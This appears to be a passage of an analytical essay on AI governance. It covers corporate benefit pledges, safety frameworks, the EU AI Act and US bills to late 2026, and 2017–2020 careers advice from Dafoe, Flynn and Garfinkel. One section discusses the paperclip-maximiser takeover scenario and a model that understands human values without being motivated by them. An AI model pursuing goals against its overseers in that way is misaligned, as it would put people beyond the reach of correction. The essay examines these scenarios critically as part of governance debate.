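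Some companies have since offered shares instead. In October 2026, Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved, as Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. The stake would be worth about $50 billion at the company's valuation earlier that year, which was close to $1 trillion. This commitment is more concrete than the Windfall Clause because it does not depend on a windfall. It is weaker in one way, since the fund is an entity within the company and is therefore unlikely to sue it to enforce the commitment. The announcement also left open who would benefit.

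OpenAI proposed giving the US government between 1% and 5% of its equity for a public wealth fund, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. The *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* describes a proposal to take 50% of the equity of AI companies with at least $200 million a year in related receipts. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may be seeking insurance against regulation and other threats. If so, this fits Leung's account of their motives quite well, but it also means that such offers depend on a credible threat from government.

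Companies can also easily undo promises about distant AI while no outsider has the right to object. For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence. The two companies could drop this clause by mutual agreement, and it appeared to end in April 2026, as Willison (2026) records in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

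### The record to December 2026

Safety frameworks are the strongest evidence for Leung's claim that companies were better placed to begin. A safety framework is a company's own policy on which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards the company needs before going further. Anthropic published one in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. Governments then took up the idea, in the same sequence as with DNA synthesis, except that this time the state made it compulsory. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, requires risk assessment plans for frontier models and reports of safety incidents, according to Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Developments* (2026).

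Companies have also given outsiders more access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access much like that of its employees. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from narrow redactions. The following month, OpenAI announced arrangements with METR and three other assessors. By then, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) had described the leading companies' efforts as a national system of self-government. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report that October was sharply critical in places, so the scrutiny is real. But the companies decide who gets access and on what terms, which leaves Leung's question about recourse unanswered.

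Her claim that companies have enough reason to act in the public interest has held up worst. Anthropic's original framework committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. A company that pauses alone risks falling behind competitors that carry on, so this was always the hardest kind of promise for one company to keep. A law that bound all of them would remove much of that difficulty.

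The European Union's AI Act is such a law for some duties. It took effect in 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice, drafted by independent experts with advice from companies and others, supplies the detail. This is very close to the regulation that Leung's critic described, and it counts against her claim that states are ill-equipped. But the Commission's 2021 proposal largely overlooked general-purpose models, and legislators had to add rules for them during the negotiations, which gives her claim some support.

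The United States supports Leung's argument better. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Kahn's *The times they are a-changin'* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the White House was softening its opposition to regulation as a public backlash grew. By early December 2026, three major proposals were before Congress or in draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None has become law, eight years after Leung warned that governments would act too late. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies, giving officials the close view of the technology that she thought only companies had. Most of its measures would not take effect until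 18 months after it passed.

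## Whether the audience should join the field, and how

Whoever writes the rules for AI needs people who understand the subject, and in 2017 there were very few. Dafoe therefore ended his Boston talk by recruiting. He said the field could use "virtually every skill set", from administrators to people who could model technology races, survey the public, or decide what FHI should tell the press after the next self-driving car accident. He pointed the audience to a career guide and a reading list, and invited them to contact him. The career guide was probably the one by Brundage that Wiblin (2017) had announced that June in *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists*. Two years later, O'Keefe ended his Windfall Clause talk with a similar invitation to email him.

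Dafoe told Labenz that AI strategy was where AI safety had been two years earlier, when only a handful of people in the world worked on it seriously and full-time. He had given similar talks to political scientists, and none of the doctoral students thought the subject was crazy, though one said there was now no need to quit smoking. The obstacle was their discipline, which gave little support to work on the future. At Yale, someone asked how he would study it empirically.

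### Flynn's advice to wait

In September 2017, Carrick Flynn was more discouraging to would-be recruits. He managed FHI's AI strategy programme and had been FHI's main recruiter for over a year. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (Flynn, 2017), he warned that a large majority of interested people, even extremely talented ones, would find it hard to contribute directly in the near term. Dafoe, Leung and Garfinkel had commented on early drafts, so the group knew it was attracting more people than it could use.

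Flynn thought the main obstacle to progress in the field was that its questions were too tangled and poorly defined for ordinary research methods. He called the work of sorting them out "disentanglement research". Garfinkel gave the example of listing the ways AI might develop. It might improve steadily, as industrial technology did, or leap suddenly from roughly present-day systems to ones better than people at nearly everything. A good list of such scenarios would let researchers say that a policy would help in two of them but not in a third, but nobody had one. Flynn said that skill at disentanglement research was rare, that he had tried it himself and failed, and that past success was the only reliable sign of it.

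He thought most policy work had to wait until someone did this. He did not know whether governments should tighten or loosen intellectual property law for machine learning, set up a national AI laboratory, or make developers strictly liable for accidents. A wrong choice could be hard to undo, since an arms race is easier to start than to stop. He was confident only in recommending that governments fund safety research, commit to the common good and avoid arms races. He tentatively suggested joint international research projects as well, but Brundage, who reviewed the draft, pointed out that large new projects could leak information and politicise the issue.

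Research groups also lacked the managers and administrators they needed to grow. Flynn's advice therefore depended on what a person could already do.

| Reader | Flynn's advice in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Has a record of disentangling such questions | Get in touch now, even if it means putting other work on hold |
| Knows China, international relations, forecasting, law, quantitative social science or high-level policymaking | Get in touch, even if unsure of being good enough |
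| Is an experienced manager or administrator | Apply for operations jobs, of which FHI alone had four to fill |
| Has just left university and is undecided | Consider a junior operations job for a few years |
| Anyone else | Build skills, seek an influential position, especially in the US federal government, and be ready to act at short notice |

Flynn had entered FHI through operations himself, flying from the United States on four days' notice for a three-week contract as an office manager. But one reviewer cautioned against encouraging highly qualified people to take junior jobs in the hope of moving straight into research, and Flynn thought the reviewer was probably right.

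Flynn's talk the following year, *AI governance landscape* (Flynn, 2018), seems to have given much the same career advice. According to a machine-written abstract, Flynn called for more coordination, less racing and a wider range of people involved, and encouraged listeners to build skills, seek influential careers and help the community grow.

One online reader of Flynn's post accepted that early mistakes can be hard to reverse but argued that delay has the same problem. If AI strategists made no recommendations, people who cared less about rigour and welfare would make theirs, and whoever gained influence early would tend to keep it. Another reader asked why the movement was spending years training its own members when professors with the relevant expertise held office hours. This reader proposed small independent teams, each with, say, a machine learning expert, a historian, an investor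 and a game theorist. If several teams reached the same conclusion, that would be good evidence for it.

Later events have supported the objection to waiting. In 2020, Anderljung still hoped to have somewhat solid recommendations "a few years down the line", and the European Commission proposed its AI law in 2021, before the strategic questions were settled. Flynn's advice to take up influential positions was sensible on either view, since people in government can act on whatever is known when a decision comes up. The post is now labelled "No longer endorsed".

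### Garfinkel's Englishman

Flynn wrote for people who had already decided that AI mattered most. In London in November 2018, Garfinkel asked the effective altruism movement to re-examine that decision before its commitment to AI grew. AI was still a small part of the movement's spending, at about 5% of Open Philanthropy's grants, but career advisers were promoting the field and quite a few people were changing jobs to enter it.

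Garfinkel began with an argument he thought many people found intuitive, which was that people should work on AI because effects on future generations matter most, technology will make the future very different, and AI will probably change it more than almost any other technology. He accepted the premises but said the conclusion didn't follow, because importance does not guarantee what he called leverage. There is leverage only if something could go one way or the other, and the result is likely to last far into the future and be foreseeably good or bad. Electricity and the wheel transformed the world, but it is hard to imagine what one person could have done early on to make their long-run effects better. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well would have had the same difficulty.

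A listener objected that AI differs from a steam engine because it solves problems. Garfinkel thought the objection had some merit. People might hand over more and more responsibility to machines until they could no longer take it back, and that would be a turning point. But if the handover took a thousand years, people in 2018 could do little to shape it.

Online readers of Garfinkel's talk suggested two more differences between AI and earlier technologies. The first was that an AI accident might kill everyone, which a steam engine could not do, and that safety research and policy could make such an accident less likely. That would give people leverage, but it assumes that the argument about accidents is right, which Garfinkel also questioned. The second was that AI can be built in many ways, whereas a wheel has to be round. Once companies and customers have settled on one kind of system,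 switching may be expensive, so early choices could last. This shows that the outcome could vary, but people would still need to know which kind of system to prefer.

The historical example is also less bleak than it looks. An Englishman in the 1780s could have joined the campaign against the slave trade, whose London committee formed in 1787. Historians disagree about how far abolition depended on the campaigners, but the campaigners' aim was clear and its value has lasted. They worked on laws and institutions in an industrialising country and did not need to predict what steam engines would do. If that counts as leverage, the example favours working on governance over trying to steer the technology itself.

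### Instability, lock-in and accidents

Garfinkel then examined three more specific reasons to work on AI. The first was that AI could make the world less stable. It might shift power between countries, favour attack over defence, cause accidental escalation, or leave governments guessing at what their rivals' systems could do. He found these dangers plausible and badly neglected, but hardly anyone had studied whether AI would be destabilising. He also said, admitting that it sounded callous, that even a mid-sized war might make little difference to the far future. Dafoe's Boston argument avoids the doubt about mid-sized wars because it concerns the very largest ones. It doesn't help settle whether AI would be destabilising, since the record of past wars cannot show how much AI would add to the risk.

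The second reason was lock-in, the possibility that a decision made early becomes permanent. The US Constitution and the outcome of the Second World War, for example, have shaped the world for generations. Garfinkel replied that very few choices last for many centuries, with the major religions the clearest exceptions. He added that the people making such choices could seldom have predicted which would turn out well. He thought irreversible decisions about AI were unlikely soon, even if progress was quick. History may be a poor guide here, though, because an AI system that enforced a set of rules could in principle be copied indefinitely, whereas rulers die and their successors change course.

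He spent longest on accidents. In the standard story, which comes mainly from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one system suddenly becomes far more capable than any other. Its makers give it a simple goal, such as producing paperclips, and it turns the world's resources into paperclips because nobody can stop it. Garfinkel, who stressed that he was not a technical researcher, raised a doubt about each step:

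- He saw no clear reason to expect such a huge jump by a single system.
- Machine learning usually works in the other order, with developers supplying a goal or feedback first and the system becoming capable under its guidance.
- The story relies on human preferences being too subtle to state, yet machines already learned things that nobody could state precisely, such as how to recognise a face or fly a helicopter.

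He also thought the written case was thin. Most of it predated the rise of deep learning, the method behind most recent progress, and it relied on toy examples and abstract ideas such as "optimization power". Many AI researchers who heard a summary found the argument implausible, but few sceptics had written a careful reply.

One reader of his talk defended the older writing, arguing that the paperclip story was meant to illustrate points such as that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals, not to predict when the goal goes in. This reader added that a catastrophic accident is possible whether the goal comes before or after the capability. A second reader answered that a programmer will at least try to give the system human values, so disaster is likely only if this is difficult. Years later, another reader pointed to Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model rewrites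 its own answers to be more ethical and then trains on the rewrites.

That example supports Garfinkel on one point, because it shows that developers can use a model's grasp of human values even when nobody has fully written those values down. But a system can understand what people want without being motivated to do it. His comparison with face recognition doesn't address that, so his criticism weakened the paperclip story more than the worry behind it.

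### Changing reasons

The readers' exchange touched on Garfinkel's warning about "justification drift", in which a community stays just as interested in AI while its reasons change. He said this might be a sign of motivated reasoning, and he thought the movement was vulnerable to it because AI was fun to talk about and had become part of the movement's culture. Expert sceptics would not spend time on a detailed rebuttal, and other doubters feared looking ignorant. People also won't know for a very long time whether their attempts to influence the distant future worked.

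When asked whether he had seen any drift, he cited his own case. He had first come to the subject because of accidents but now put relatively more weight on instability. Some technical researchers had also given up the idea of one sudden jump but remained just as worried about accidents.

This kind of drift is hard to interpret, because people who learn more ought to change their reasons. It helps to check whether their confidence fell when the original reason weakened, and whether the new reason would have persuaded someone who had never believed the old one. Garfinkel similarly recommended asking people who worried about AI exactly why they did, and writing down the answers. He also urged a sceptical doctoral student in machine learning to publish objections, even as simple blog posts.

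Despite all this, he was fairly optimistic about careers in AI safety and governance. He knew of no cause that offered high assurance of improving the far future. He could put a rough lower limit on the danger from nuclear war and pandemics, but not from AI. Still, there were plausible ways to have an effect on AI, and probably fewer than a hundred people worldwide worked on its technical safety or governance with the very long term in mind. One more capable person could therefore make a noticeable difference.

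He also rejected the reply that advanced AI was too distant to bother with, because he thought it would be hard to put the chance of interesting developments within 30 years below about 1%. Progress since then has made that figure look extremely cautious.

### Dafoe's theory of impact

Garfinkel's test requires people to foresee the effects of their work. Dafoe's essay *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020) suggests a way to be useful without much foresight. It first argues that the concern extends beyond a single superintelligent agent. AI might instead develop as an "ecology" of systems, many of them more like services or companies than agents, or as a general-purpose technology like electricity. In the latter case, even mundane AI could create structural risks, for example by undermining nuclear deterrence. Such risks could also make an existential catastrophe more likely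 indirectly.

Dafoe then contrasted two views of what research is for. On the product model, its value lies in the written answers, as with vaccine research. On the field-building model, most of the value comes from researchers gaining expertise, credibility and contacts, and training newcomers, so that somebody competent is ready to advise when an important decision arrives. He estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from things other than the written product. He still thought that aiming for good papers might be the best way to get those other benefits.

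Dafoe's example was the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped Leo Szilard see the danger early. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, Soviet–American bargaining, technical details and the personalities involved, which nobody could have planned for. He concluded that any blueprint for controlling AI written many years ahead was almost guaranteed to fail, but that trying to write one would prepare people for the real negotiation.

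This is a better account of policy work than Flynn's sequence, in which researchers settle the strategy and others then carry it out. It also explains why a group with few firm recommendations might still be worth funding. But the 80% is Dafoe's judgement and he did not derive it from anything, and the model is hard to test. If growth counts as success, a field can look successful for years before any of its members improves a decision. The nuclear example is mixed evidence, since brilliant and well-connected experts helped write the American plan and international control failed anyway.

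### How many people, and which jobs

By 2020, Garfinkel had become more worried that AI was taking too large a share of longtermists. In the fireside chat, he suggested it would be great if about one in five fully engaged longtermists worked on AI. Anderljung asked whether the current figure was more like three or four in five, and Garfinkel said it felt like more than half, though he wasn't sure. This is consistent with his London talk, because a field can be tiny compared with the world's problems and still occupy most of a small community.

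Garfinkel wanted some of these people to compare causes instead, or to study whether longtermists should save their money for later generations to spend. Within AI, he wanted more work on what exactly the risk was. He called the time of his London talk a low point, when many people had changed their reasons for worrying about AI without publishing the new ones. The writing had improved since then. Paul Christiano, for example, had argued that AI could be dangerous even if it advanced gradually. But too much of the writing was still short blog posts. Newcomers also tended to assume that insiders had worked everything out in unpublished documents, so they picked a narrow topic and didn't examine the basic case. Garfinkel returned to that case that July in a long interview, published as Lempel, Wiblin and Harris's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020). He then invited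 questions about the interview in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*.

People who still wanted to enter the field had few openings. Anderljung described the GovAI Fellowship, which offered three months of research to ten people a year. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington, had similar positions, and DeepMind and OpenAI had some junior ones. He thought there were probably fewer than a dozen such roles a year. He advised people to look more widely, for instance at the ethics and policy teams of Microsoft or Facebook, and to test their interest by writing a dissertation on the subject. Garfinkel, whose advice to his past self was to "get really lucky", had entered when Dafoe was looking for research assistants and hardly anyone else applied.

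Entry had become much easier by 2025, at least at the training stage. GovAI's fellowships that year had more than seven times the earlier intake, and its research staff exceeded the dozen that Anderljung had hoped for. But that staff grew by only six during the year, so most fellows had to find work elsewhere. Finding it is more realistic than it was in 2020, because companies, governments and other institutes now employ people to work on these problems.

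### Whether the recruitment worked

The speakers themselves did well. Dafoe went to DeepMind, and Garfinkel came to lead GovAI. O'Keefe was a policy researcher at OpenAI by January 2020, judging by the title of a question session that links to Flynn's post. Flynn, GovAI's founding assistant director, became a research fellow at CSET, according to Brookings' *Carrick Flynn*. All four were already in the field when they spoke, so we can't tell from their careers whether the talks brought anyone else into it.

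Career advisers nonetheless use such stories to recruit. *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* (2021) describes Garfinkel's path from a physics, mathematics and philosophy degree to acting director of GovAI just before discussing how readers can assess their own fit. Examples like this leave out everyone who followed similar advice and did not find a job. Some applicants in the wider movement were evidently disappointed. By March 2019, the EA Forum had a post whose title called it "really, really hard to get hired by an EA organisation", and a comment on it linked to advice from Flynn, who had already told people that most of them would have to wait.

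No known study isolates the effect of the EA Global talks on careers in AI governance. Such a study would have to compare people who heard the talks with similar people who did not, because people at such a conference are already unusually interested in changing jobs. The few first-hand accounts suggest that personal contact and long involvement in the movement mattered more. Anderljung joined effective altruism at university, worked as a consultant, ran the movement's Swedish organisation and then applied to GovAI. Garfinkel was already interested in effective altruism when Dafoe was looking for assistants, and Flynn took a temporary contract with Dafoe. None of the three mentions a talk as the turning point. But three insiders are a very small sample, and Garfinkel and Flynn had entered the field before any of these talks took place.

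The talks probably influenced people in combination with other material. Wiblin and Harris listed Dafoe's Boston talk and Flynn's post among the links for their 2018 interview, and Flynn recommended a short EA Global talk to readers who were not yet interested in the subject. Someone who later applied for a fellowship might have come across the interview, the post and a talk, and would have trouble saying which one persuaded them.
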